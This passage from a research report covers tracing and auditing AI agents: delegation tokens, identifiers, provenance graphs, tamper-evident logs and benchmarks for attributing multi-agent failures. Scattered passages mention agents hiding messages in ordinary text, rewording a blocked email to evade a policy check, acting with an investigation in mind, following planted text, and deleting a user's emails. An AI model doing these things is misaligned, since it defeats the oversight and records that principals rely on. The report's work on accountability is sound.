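Next, A signs a narrower grant that lets the holder of B's key buy one flight for up to $800. The airline can check that A's signature matches the key in Dana's grant, that Dana allowed A to delegate, and that the new limits fall within the old ones. It does not see what A told B in ordinary messages, whether A picked B because of hidden instructions on a web page, or what other grants A has signed. If A gives three agents $800 each, all three chains are valid, but together the agents can spend $2,400, which exceeds Dana's $2,000 limit. Three airlines that each see one chain would not notice the overspending unless they shared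 a running total.

Finally, B requests a $640 ticket and attaches both grants. If B used an ordinary bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, the airline would know only that the sender had obtained the token. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends an OAuth extension that makes the sender prove it also holds a particular key. The airline can then check that the request comes from the holder of B's key and that the ticket costs less than $800. It still does not know which model wrote the request, or whether B handed the work to another agent that signs with B's key.

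Now suppose the ticket is from the wrong city, like the contractor's in the earlier example. Every signature is valid and everybody stayed within the limits. Dana may have forgotten to name the airport, A may have left it out, or B may have guessed. Newer OAuth extensions allow detailed terms, so Dana could have put the airport in the signed grant, and the airline could then have refused the sale. That only helps with details the principal thinks of in advance.

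### Where the standards stand

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, says in *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* that existing frameworks can support agents that work within a single organisation or help users reach their own data. But Dana's chain crosses three organisations. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that current mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few handovers, and cannot adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on.

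Most of the work on closing this gap happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, but it has no official standing unless a working group adopts it, and even then it is still a proposal. An individual draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), proposed in March that access tokens carry a verifiable record of every delegation, much like the grants attached to B's request. Another individual draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (IETF, 2026), counts several dozen competing proposals. It also notes that no standard yet defines a portable, unalterable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation and through which chain.

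The IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its charter in June 2026. The same month, presenters at a second IETF group, which works on identities for running software, treated agents as one more kind of running software that needs a stable, verifiable identifier (IETF, 2026). That group has since adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that explains how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol.

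In a separate effort, Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, designed a way for automated programs to sign their web requests so that a site can check who sent them (*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). By September a working group had taken over the design, and the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) specifies where a site can find the sender's public keys. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card that lists the sender's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. If a vendor uses one key to sign for all the agents it hosts, the site can identify the vendor but still has to ask it who the principal is.

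NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration of how companies could apply existing standards to their agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session that still described the demonstration as planned. The first phase would cover only agents inside enterprises. The proposal left out external agents from untrusted sources, which an overseer would have the most trouble tracing, though later phases could include some public-facing and individual agents.

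The OpenID Foundation's main contribution so far is a white paper on these problems, which it announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The paper comes from a community group that the foundation set up to discuss proposals, as described in its *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI*. So in late 2026, an airline that wanted to check Dana's whole chain could find most of the parts in published standards, but the part that joins the links across companies was still in draft.

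### How the link to a principal breaks

The most ordinary failure happens without an attacker, when people give an agent their own password or run it on their own computer under their own user account. The records then show the person doing whatever the agent does. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action because they cannot credibly deny it. The remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials and bind them to the user. Employers can require this, but a shop that sells to the public cannot, and it may not even be able to tell a customer from the customer's agent. Work on agent credentials for consumers is at an early stage, and the NIST post argues that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

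Asking the human to approve each important step instead can fail, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. A log of approvals is then proof that somebody clicked, but weak evidence of what they meant to authorise.

*IDs for AI Systems* defines an instance partly by its initial user, which suits a private chat better than an agent that takes requests from a whole team. In the case of the deleted mail server, someone other than the agent's owner had asked for the deletion, so a link to the owner would have led investigators to the victim. A better design records the authority behind each action separately. NIST mentions one such effort, transaction tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls. Even that may not be enough if the agent keeps one memory for everybody and one person's request changes how it handles another's.

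Links between agents can also go unrecorded. A user can copy the contents of one session into a new one, and the vendor will have no record that the second came from the first. A user can also combine agents from two vendors into a third that neither vendor knows about. Chan and colleagues suggest that vendors could search for similar inputs from the same user, but would reserve this invasive measure for high-stakes settings.

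An attacker who steals somebody's key can send spam or break into systems under that person's name, and the victim may lack the money or expertise to show that the identifier points to the wrong person. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore advises against treating an identifier as the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, as does requiring proof of a key that never leaves its machine. Owners can also lend their identifiers, much as adults buy alcohol for minors. An attacker may not need the key. If planted text gets B to buy a ticket for a stranger, B will sign the purchase itself, and the signature will be genuine.

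Better identification reduces privacy. An identifier that follows an agent from service to service lets investigators connect its actions, but it also lets advertisers do so, as they do with cookies. Leaked logs could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting, and Chan and colleagues add that a loss of anonymity can deter whistleblowers. One way to limit these risks is to disclose less. In an example from Ramil and colleagues, an auditor who only needs to confirm that an agent exists and has an owner receives identifiers for the agent and the owner, but nothing about the agent's model or performance. However, the agent in their example uses the same identifier on a trading platform and in a supply chain, so the two companies could still link their records of it. Preventing this would also make it harder to trace an agent that harmed both companies.

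The hardest cases are operators who never register. Anyone can download a model, run it on their own hardware and leave out the identifier. Even registration may reveal little about who is responsible, as happened on Moltbook. Services could limit how fast unidentified agents send requests and require identifiers for the riskiest actions, such as large payments or phone calls. To keep this fair to people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service that automatically issues identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections.

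They take some encouragement from those certificates. Secure connections became normal on the web without central enforcement, partly because browsers began to warn users about sites that had no certificate. The comparison seems a little optimistic, because a browser can always tell whether a website has a certificate, but a service often cannot tell whether an unlabelled visitor is an agent, a person or ordinary software. The puzzles meant to separate people from programs have become unreliable. An agent that passes as human can therefore easily evade a rule that applies only to agents.

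### Authority and cause

If the chain is complete and accurate, an overseer knows whose key signed an action, which principal's grant covered it and whether the action stayed within the grant's terms. In the overload case, the overseer would learn the names of three companies and that all three had valid permission to use the service, but not which agent caused the failure. Conversely, an agent with a forged identifier may have done nothing to bring the service down.

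Identifiers do supply one fact that the causal analysis needs, which is whether the three agents belong to strangers or to one company. Chan and colleagues note that the US commodities regulator already collects identifying information on large traders so it can add up one trader's activity across several accounts and brokers. But this works only as well as the check on who is behind each registration. If a company registers its three agents through three front companies, all three will have valid identifiers, but the records will list unrelated owners and the agents' simultaneous requests will look like a coincidence.

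## Records that can show what influenced what

Identifiers can show which agents took part in an incident and who owns them. To find out whether something one agent wrote led another to act, an overseer needs provenance, a record of where each thing came from and what went into making it.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs agent A, its client runs agent B, and both agents use a shared memory, a file of notes on the client's system. A receives an email with new bank details for one of the client's suppliers and copies them into a note marked "unverified". The next day B reads the note and pays the supplier's $9,000 invoice into the new account. The email turns out to be fraudulent. The client blames A for passing on false details, and the bookkeeping firm blames B for ignoring the warning.

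### A small provenance graph

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the main standards body for the web, supplies a vocabulary for drawing such events as a network. An entity is a thing, such as the email or the note. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as A does when it works through its inbox. PROV defines an agent more broadly than usual, as anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the two companies count as agents along with A and B. The main line of the graph is then

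email → A works through its inbox → note → B pays invoices → payment order.

A's activity used the email and generated the note, and B's activity used the note and generated the payment order. Two more links connect the agents to their principals. A acted on behalf of the bookkeeping firm, and B acted on behalf of the client. In PROV, a party that delegates work this way keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

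The graph shows that the payment order could have come from the email, but does not prove that it did. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, yet the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, B may have read forty notes and taken the bank details from a forged invoice. PROV has a "was derived from" link, but whoever draws the graph must decide when it is justified.

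### BackTracker and dependency explosion

Investigators of computer break-ins have drawn similar graphs for more than twenty years. Sardianos and colleagues trace the practice to BackTracker, a 2003 tool. It logs system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or receive data from a network. The investigator picks something suspicious, such as an altered file, and BackTracker reads the log backwards from it. If a program wrote the bad version at 11:50, the tool adds that program to the graph, then everything the program had read before 11:50, then whatever had written those things, and so on. It leaves out anything the program read later, because that cannot have affected the file.

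BackTracker logged about 1.2 million events in one day on a machine deliberately left open to attackers. Tracing back from a tampered login program narrowed these to 9,825 events. Filtering out routine files and helper programs left 28, few enough for a person to read.

Each link in such a graph means only that one thing could have affected another. When a program runs for a long time, everything it produces could depend on everything it has already read, a problem known as dependency explosion. Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user who had an email program and a browser open clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program. The user had visited only 11 websites and received 14 emails, but the graph contained 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered the file. Timing did not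 identify the source, because the connection closest in time to the file's appearance was to Google.

Their remedy, BEEP, relies on the fact that such programs mostly repeat one loop, handling a request and then waiting for the next. All 94 long-running programs they examined had this structure. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and logs when one unit leaves data in memory for another. In the staged attack, this cut the graph from 354 links to 23, which still led back to the right email and website. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%. *MPI* describes a later method that divides programs by the tasks they perform and produces cleaner graphs with less overhead.

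### Influence carried by ordinary language

These tools would not settle the argument between the bookkeeping firm and its client. The operating system could show that B's program opened the file of notes, exchanged data with a model vendor and contacted the bank. But its records would be the same if A's note had made no difference to what B did, because the influence lies in what the text means.

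Dividing B's work into units would not help much either, because a single call to the model can include all forty notes, the invoice and B's instructions. Sardianos and colleagues point out that every word in a shared context could be a cause of every later action, which makes this explosion worse than the one in the browser. They would split the context by source, so that A's note is one segment and the invoice another, and look for likely causes with methods that need little computation. An account number that appears in both the note and the payment order is a good clue. But only replaying B's run without the note would count as evidence that the note was a cause.

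*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tries to improve the search for candidate sources when a vendor gives no access to the model's internals. A small open model takes a question, such as where an account number came from, and ranks the parts of the agent's history that bear on it. The method beat others based on open models by up to 40.9% on a standard measure of how high the true source ranks. A ranking by a second model is still indirect evidence about what affected the first, so it seems best suited to deciding which replays to run.

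Agents' own software can also erase evidence of what influenced them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests of programs that merge and tidy an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the program kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. If that happened to A's note, B would read the new bank details without the word "unverified", and neither agent's behaviour would look odd. Storing a label of authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that these omissions caused in the tests. In another test they cite, software that condensed an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, much as Summer Yue's instruction was lost before her agent deleted her emails.

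Shah and Kathrotia want a record at each of eight points where information moves, including when text enters the model's context, when software condenses it, and when one agent delegates to another. They tried this on 240 runs with planted faults. The records revealed the root causes, as well as violations that logs of tool calls alone did not show.

### How a log exposes tampering

In a dispute, the log often belongs to one of the parties. Suppose the client keeps this log of the five events. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

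| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A receives the email | 000 | 4f2 |
| 2 | A writes the note, marked "unverified" | 4f2 | 91c |
| 3 | B reads the note | 91c | d07 |
| 4 | B orders the payment | d07 | 3ae |
| 5 | The bank confirms the payment | 3ae | b58 |

The client's software computes each entry's hash from its number, its text and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries into a hash chain. If the client later deletes the word "unverified" from entry 2, anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will no longer get the 91c stored in entry 3. The client could hide this by recomputing the hashes of entries 2 to 5. The chain would be consistent again, but its last hash would no longer be b58. To expose the change, somebody outside the client's control must already hold b58, which is why designers have logs publish a hash at regular intervals.

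Deleting entry 3 also breaks the chain, because entry 4 contains d07 and no remaining entry has that hash. An event that never reaches the log is harder to notice, because the software computes the hashes without it and the resulting four-entry chain is valid. Sequence numbers help if each message gets its number before anyone can drop it. The log then runs 1, 2, 4, 5, and the gap shows that a message is missing, but not what the message contained. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping a separate count for each channel, such as messages between agents or writes to memory. But if a dishonest recorder assigns the numbers itself, it can skip the event and give the next one the number 3.

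Suppose an employee of the client used a private chat that nobody logs to tell B to ignore warnings. All five entries would still be present, in order and unaltered, so the log would have integrity. But it would be incomplete, because it would omit the instruction that mattered most.

In larger systems, the software hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the log's keeper to every entry beneath it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version for logs whose keeper is not trusted. The keeper has to prove on request that a given entry is in the log, and that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, the proof for one entry takes 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a plain hash chain.

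Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody must request these proofs, because tampering goes undiscovered if nobody checks for it. The people who check must also compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest keeper could show them different histories. Anyone allowed to write to the log can also add false or meaningless entries, which the log will preserve along with the true ones.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each of these layers adds, using an artificial log of 10,000 agent events. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions in nine of ten positions, missing them only at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Hashing the entries into trees caught those too. Neither layer detected a second, internally consistent history that branched off from the first. Detecting that required publishing the trees' roots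 on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company can rewrite. They chose a blockchain so that companies can check each other's logs without having agreed on a neutral record keeper. Completeness is an "explicit non-goal" of the design.

Other proposals describe similar limits. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026) can distinguish a gap in the numbering from an altered entry, but it needs a hash stored elsewhere to detect that someone has rewritten the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a published hash can show that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but that other controls must establish who wrote it and whether they had the authority to.

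### Preparing the evidence in advance

Sardianos and colleagues assume that the suspects themselves produce the record. Agents may act with a later investigation in mind, and whoever runs part of the logging may be helping them. The design therefore borrows forensic readiness from conventional computer forensics, which means arranging before an incident to have the evidence an investigation will need.

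Before the agents start work, the company that deploys them signs and publishes a readiness statement. It lists the channels the company will record and the known channels it won't, what it will save for replays, when alarms should go off and how long it will keep the records. An investigator can later use the statement to tell whether absent evidence has gone missing or the company never promised to collect it.

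Recorders then log calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. They run outside the agents, sign their entries with keys in protected hardware, and don't follow instructions in the text they capture. They label each piece of text by source when it arrives, and nobody can change the label afterwards. In the bookkeeping case, the recorder would label the email as untrusted. When A copied the email's contents into memory with no recorded check, the system could raise an alarm and hold B's payment until a person approved it. The entries form a provenance graph that uses PROV's vocabulary, including the links from agents to principals.

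The design grades evidence from E0, a story based on correlations, to E3, which names a principal. The grade a finding can reach depends on these preparations, and later work cannot make up for missing ones. Without sealed recording, no finding can rise above E0. Investigators can reach E2 and claim a cause if the company has listed its recorded channels, saved what replays need and declared its thresholds. For E3, the organisations involved must also have agreed before the incident to publish the roots of their logs continuously and to disclose the contents under legal process.

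The agreement matters because no design can stop a dishonest recorder within a single organisation, only make the false record conflict with somebody else's. If the client's recorder had left out the word "unverified" from the start, the client's hash chain would show no error. But the bookkeeping firm's own log of what A wrote would still contain the word, so an investigator would know that one of the logs was wrong. A third record, perhaps from the vendor whose model received the note, might show which.

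This gives anyone with something to hide a good reason not to join. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, would probably not sign such an agreement. A marketplace could require its members to sign one, but nobody could require it in an open environment. The highest grade of evidence is therefore hardest to get in open environments, where principals are already hardest to find.

### Tests of the proposals

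Sardianos and colleagues report no tests of their design, but other projects have tested some of the same ideas, mostly in simulation.

In *AUDITA*, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. Forged entries led the system to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the record, but had no effect on the signed version. Deleting entries widened the range within which the system reports responsibility, but the range always contained the true value, and the system flagged every deletion. When the experimenters moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, the system missed responsibility of 0.157, on a scale of 0 to 1 for each agent, but never assigned anyone too much responsibility as a result.

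The two designs differ in how much they rely on what agents report. *AUDITA* treats a citation as evidence that one message led to another, and builds its graph from these citations. Sardianos and colleagues would store an agent's explanation of its behaviour but draw no causal link from it, because language models' stated reasons often don't match what determined their output. *AUDITA* replays each cause before reporting it, which should catch false citations. An omitted citation seems more dangerous, since it could keep the real source out of the analysis altogether.

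Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a record must contain for someone to judge an agent's conduct from it. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. A log that contains only the final email cannot show whether the agent sent it routinely or reworded it to get around the policy. If a log has no field for approvals, its other entries cannot show whether an action that needed approval had it, however many there are. They also found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any protection against tampering. In their experiments, they could partly recover information about responsibility even when the usual logs were missing.

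| Design | What it records | Tests | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sardianos and colleagues | five points outside the agents | none | channels without a recorder |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | each action, from proposal and approval to effect | artificial logs and 38 events from real coding runs | events that never reach the recorder |
| *AUDITA* | signed messages with citations | simulated robots and teams of language models | influence outside the recorded channel |
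| Shah and Kathrotia | eight kinds of transfer in the software around the model | 240 runs with planted faults | side channels and compromised software |

All four share the weakness in the last column. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day let outsiders verify that an unmodified recorder was running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it would not cover channels outside that hardware. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a recorder can copy every word without revealing what they communicated.

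### Reasons, secrets, privacy and cost

In the bookkeeping dispute, even a complete log could show that B received the word "unverified" and paid anyway, but not whether the warning affected the decision. Asking B would not settle this, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. For that reason, Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model write the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the log because its form varies between vendors, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a vendor's contract may forbid keeping it.

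Trade secrets also cause problems in court. Sardianos and colleagues note that defendants often cannot inspect the proprietary systems that generate the evidence against them. Published roots partly address this problem because a vendor can use them to prove that a log is genuine without revealing the model behind it, but the defendant still cannot examine how that model works.

Logs of emails, payments and customer records also raise privacy concerns. The flight recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in the batch becomes readable. *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of old entries but keep their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks.

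Sardianos and colleagues would likewise keep hashes for years and contents for less time. They consider six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for keeping logs, short given how long intrusions can go unnoticed and lawsuits can last. But the text can't be recovered from a hash. If the client had erased the contents of entry 2 before the case came to court, b58 could prove that the entry had existed, but the word "unverified" would be lost unless somebody had another copy.

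Recording itself seems to add little delay or expense. The flight recorder took about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record. Nobody has yet measured the full overhead of the design by Sardianos and colleagues, which would add live monitoring and many replays for each suspected cause.

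## Experiments in finding the agent at fault from a log

Someone has to read even a complete log, and the log of a team of agents can run to more than a hundred steps. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can do this reading. In the usual experiment, a language model acts as the judge. It receives the log of a team that failed at a task, such as answering a question that takes some research, and must name the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong. The researchers then compare the judge's answer with a label that people chose beforehand.

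### Which step to look for

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, started this line of work and defined its target. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a step t at which agent i made a mistake, replace the mistake with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts:

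(i\*, t\*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

This is the but-for test applied to single steps, so there is no decisive error in an overdetermined failure, such as a run with two separate mistakes that would each spoil the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that the later steps change "to ensure correctness", which could mean that the second mistake is repaired too. But then the first mistake in a run would almost always be the decisive one.

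Suppose a team of AI agents has to find out when a museum opened. A planner assigns the work at step 1. A searcher makes up a year, 1962, and reports it at step 2. A checker approves the year at step 3, and a writer gives it as the answer at step 4. A correct report at step 2 would have led to a correct answer, so the searcher made the decisive error.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark (a standard set of test cases), released in April, that instead targets the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The team could still have recovered after step 2 because the checker's job was to catch made-up facts, so the blame falls on the checker at step 3. Formally, failure is inevitable once every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, that definition might point to step 4, since the writer could still have noticed the error. The people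 who label the runs therefore also have to consider whose job it was to catch the error.

The agent at fault in a run can thus depend on which of the two definitions is used. A developer who wants to repair the team may be happy to fix both agents. If the searcher and the checker belonged to different companies, each would have a reason to prefer the definition that puts the other's agent at fault.

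### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each produced one log of at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and range from 5 to 130 steps.

Three specialists divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent and step at fault, gave a reason, and noted whether they were sure. Each specialist was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first labels. The three discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. Until that check, each of the other labels was one specialist's judgement. The whole process took 84 hours.

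The researchers then tried three methods with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. These are the average results over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the question:

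| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at finding the agent (53.5%) and another at finding the step (14.2%). The best step score is less than three percentage points above that of random guessing, which does fairly well because most of the logs are short. On the longest logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

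The judges did better when their results were totalled across the Magentic-One logs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That helps a developer decide what to improve, but is of little use for determining who was at fault in a particular incident.

### Fuller logs and partial replays

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not all the input it had. If the museum log shows only the searcher's report, a reader cannot tell whether the searcher invented 1962 or copied it from a document the planner had supplied. Chen and colleagues estimate that such gaps make at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably.

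Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts they treat as separate components. The logs include each component's instructions, inputs and outputs, and each run comes with a working copy of the system. GPT-4o again served as the judge, this time with tools for moving around the log and access to the correct answer. Given only the outputs, it identified the right agent in 54% of the runs and the right step in 17%. Given the full logs, it identified the agent in 66% and the step in 30%. The runs and the model were the same, so the improvement came from the extra information in the logs.

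The 66% is less impressive given that agents that browse the web or edit code were responsible for roughly half of the failures in this benchmark. A judge that always blamed such an agent might be right about half the time without reading the log. Mistakes near the start of a run were also hard to find, since a bad plan often does no visible damage until much later. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge located 8% of the mistaken steps in the first third of the log and 52% of those in the last third.

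Chen and colleagues also used the working copies for replays. The judge names up to three suspect steps. The system then runs again up to each one, with a changed request that steers the agent away from the suspected mistake, and the judge checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised the scores slightly, to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step. Without the correct answer, which an overseer may not have after a real incident, the scores were 60.6% and 27.6%.

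The replays stop after three steps because longer ones pick up too much random variation, and because many runs would fail anyway through flaws in the system's design. A successful replay therefore shows only that the agent behaved better for a few steps. An error counts as decisive only if the task would have succeeded without it, and the replays are too short to show that. They also don't meet the standard that Sardianos and colleagues set for a causal claim.

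### Tracing how a mistake spreads

Two methods from the autumn of 2026 try to extract more information from the original Who&When logs by working out which steps depended on which. In September, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model list the suspicious steps and draw a network around them. An arrow can link one step to another only if the first came earlier, was necessary for the second, and was enough to bring it about. The model picks an initial suspect from this network. A smaller model then writes a corrected version of the run and estimates how much closer the final answer would get to the truth as each step is corrected. It uses these estimates to compare the suspect with its neighbours in the network.

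In one case from Wang and colleagues, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web agent returned an incomplete description of the language at step 8, the coordinating agent passed it on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from it at step 12. Their method estimates that correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem, and that correcting step 12 would have helped most, so it identifies the assistant as the agent at fault. When no single correction would rescue the run, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction would help most. Their method can therefore always identify an agent at fault, even when the failure is overdetermined.

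They tested DCFA with six models. On average, it found the right step in 44.8% of the algorithm-built logs and 20.7% of the hand-built ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the best earlier method they tested. Its best results with a single model were 53.2% on the algorithm-built logs, with DeepSeek-R1, and 24.1% on the hand-built ones, with GPT-5. But DCFA uses the correct answer throughout, so these scores aren't comparable with those of methods that work without it.

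In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) described a method called EMFA that does work without it. EMFA starts where the failure became visible, usually the final answer, and traces the information back through the steps that supplied it. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where an agent passed it on and where one corrected it. A separate search looks for loops, in which agents repeat the same fruitless action. Each search proposes at most two suspects, and the model judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In the museum case, EMFA would probably mark the searcher as the source of the error and the checker as a carrier.

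Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with ten earlier methods, none of which was given the correct answer, on the full Who&When benchmark. The method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which also arranges the steps by cause, came closest to EMFA's performance.

| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Algorithm-built: agent | Algorithm-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
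| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA has the best step scores in this comparison, but there are only 58 hand-built logs, and it leads by just two logs on that set. Some of the rivals' figures come from their own papers, so the conditions may not match exactly. The improvement over 2025 is much too large to be explained this way.

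### What raised the scores

The evidence for fuller logs is the clearest, because Chen and colleagues changed only what the judge could see. The evidence for causal structure is nearly as clear. Liao and colleagues had a model choose the suspects directly, without tracing errors or loops, and kept the final check the same. The step scores fell from 32.8% to 19.0% on the hand-built logs and from 50.0% to 29.4% on the others.

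Stronger models seem to help about as much as causal analysis. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the logs one step at a time, with no causal analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified the agent at fault in 82.1% of the hand-built logs and the faulty step in 35.7%. On the algorithm-built logs, it scored 66.7% and 50.8%. These figures are close to EMFA's or above them, but EMFA used the much older GPT-4o. The results are also not strictly comparable, because the percentages are consistent with a test on only about half of the logs.

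Zheng and colleagues' results seem to show a trend with model size or capability, although they see no clear one. All five of the recent commercial models beat all seven of the small open models at finding the step, on both kinds of log. The small models may also hold more relevant information than appears in their answers. A simple classifier applied to one small model's internal activations found the step in 47.6% of the algorithm-built logs, compared with 14.3% for the same model with the best prompt. But the classifier was trained on other labelled logs from the benchmark, so it could have learned some of the labellers' habits.

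A newer model does not improve every method. EMFA did worse with three recent open models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its detailed instructions suit the model it was developed on. The instructions include rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. Such rules can raise a score by matching the labellers' conventions, which other labellers might not share. None of these studies combined full logs, causal tracing and the strongest models, so it is unclear how far the gains from each would add up.

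### How far people agree

All these scores treat the human label as the truth. When Chen and colleagues' labellers worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the finished benchmark shows no disagreement.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) kept the disagreements among its annotators. Three specialists each read the same 289 logs and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three specialists, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one. Many of these differences came from different ideas of how the team of agents should have worked. For example, one specialist might expect the agents to search the web first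 and consider it a mistake to start by writing code, while another might accept either approach.

In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking reasonable answers wrong. They had models read each log several times, ranked the steps by how often they came up in the models' answers, and compared this ranking with one based on the specialists' votes. On the hand-built logs, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1 on the main measure, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. This does not show that the models would reliably find a single culprit. Some of the marks made by only one specialist may also be mistakes rather than differences of opinion.

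People agree more on what kind of thing went wrong. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examines failed attempts by AI systems at penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The labellers could assign several root causes to each failure. On average, two labellers agreed in 88% of cases on whether a given type of cause applied, or 0.71 on a scale that adjusts for chance agreement. *ASCon* (2026) goes further and defines the task so that a correct answer can list several agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure.

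Human labelling is slow, and the specialists who worked for In and colleagues needed about 346 hours. *ReCast* (2026) therefore used three AI judges to label 1,496 failed runs. They were unanimous on 766 and split two to one on 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. This takes much less human work, but the judges read each log all at once, the method that did worst in 2025 at finding the faulty step. They were newer models and probably did better than GPT-4o, but three judges can still agree because they make the same kind of mistake, and a method that scores well against their labels may make it too.

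### A simulation with known culprits

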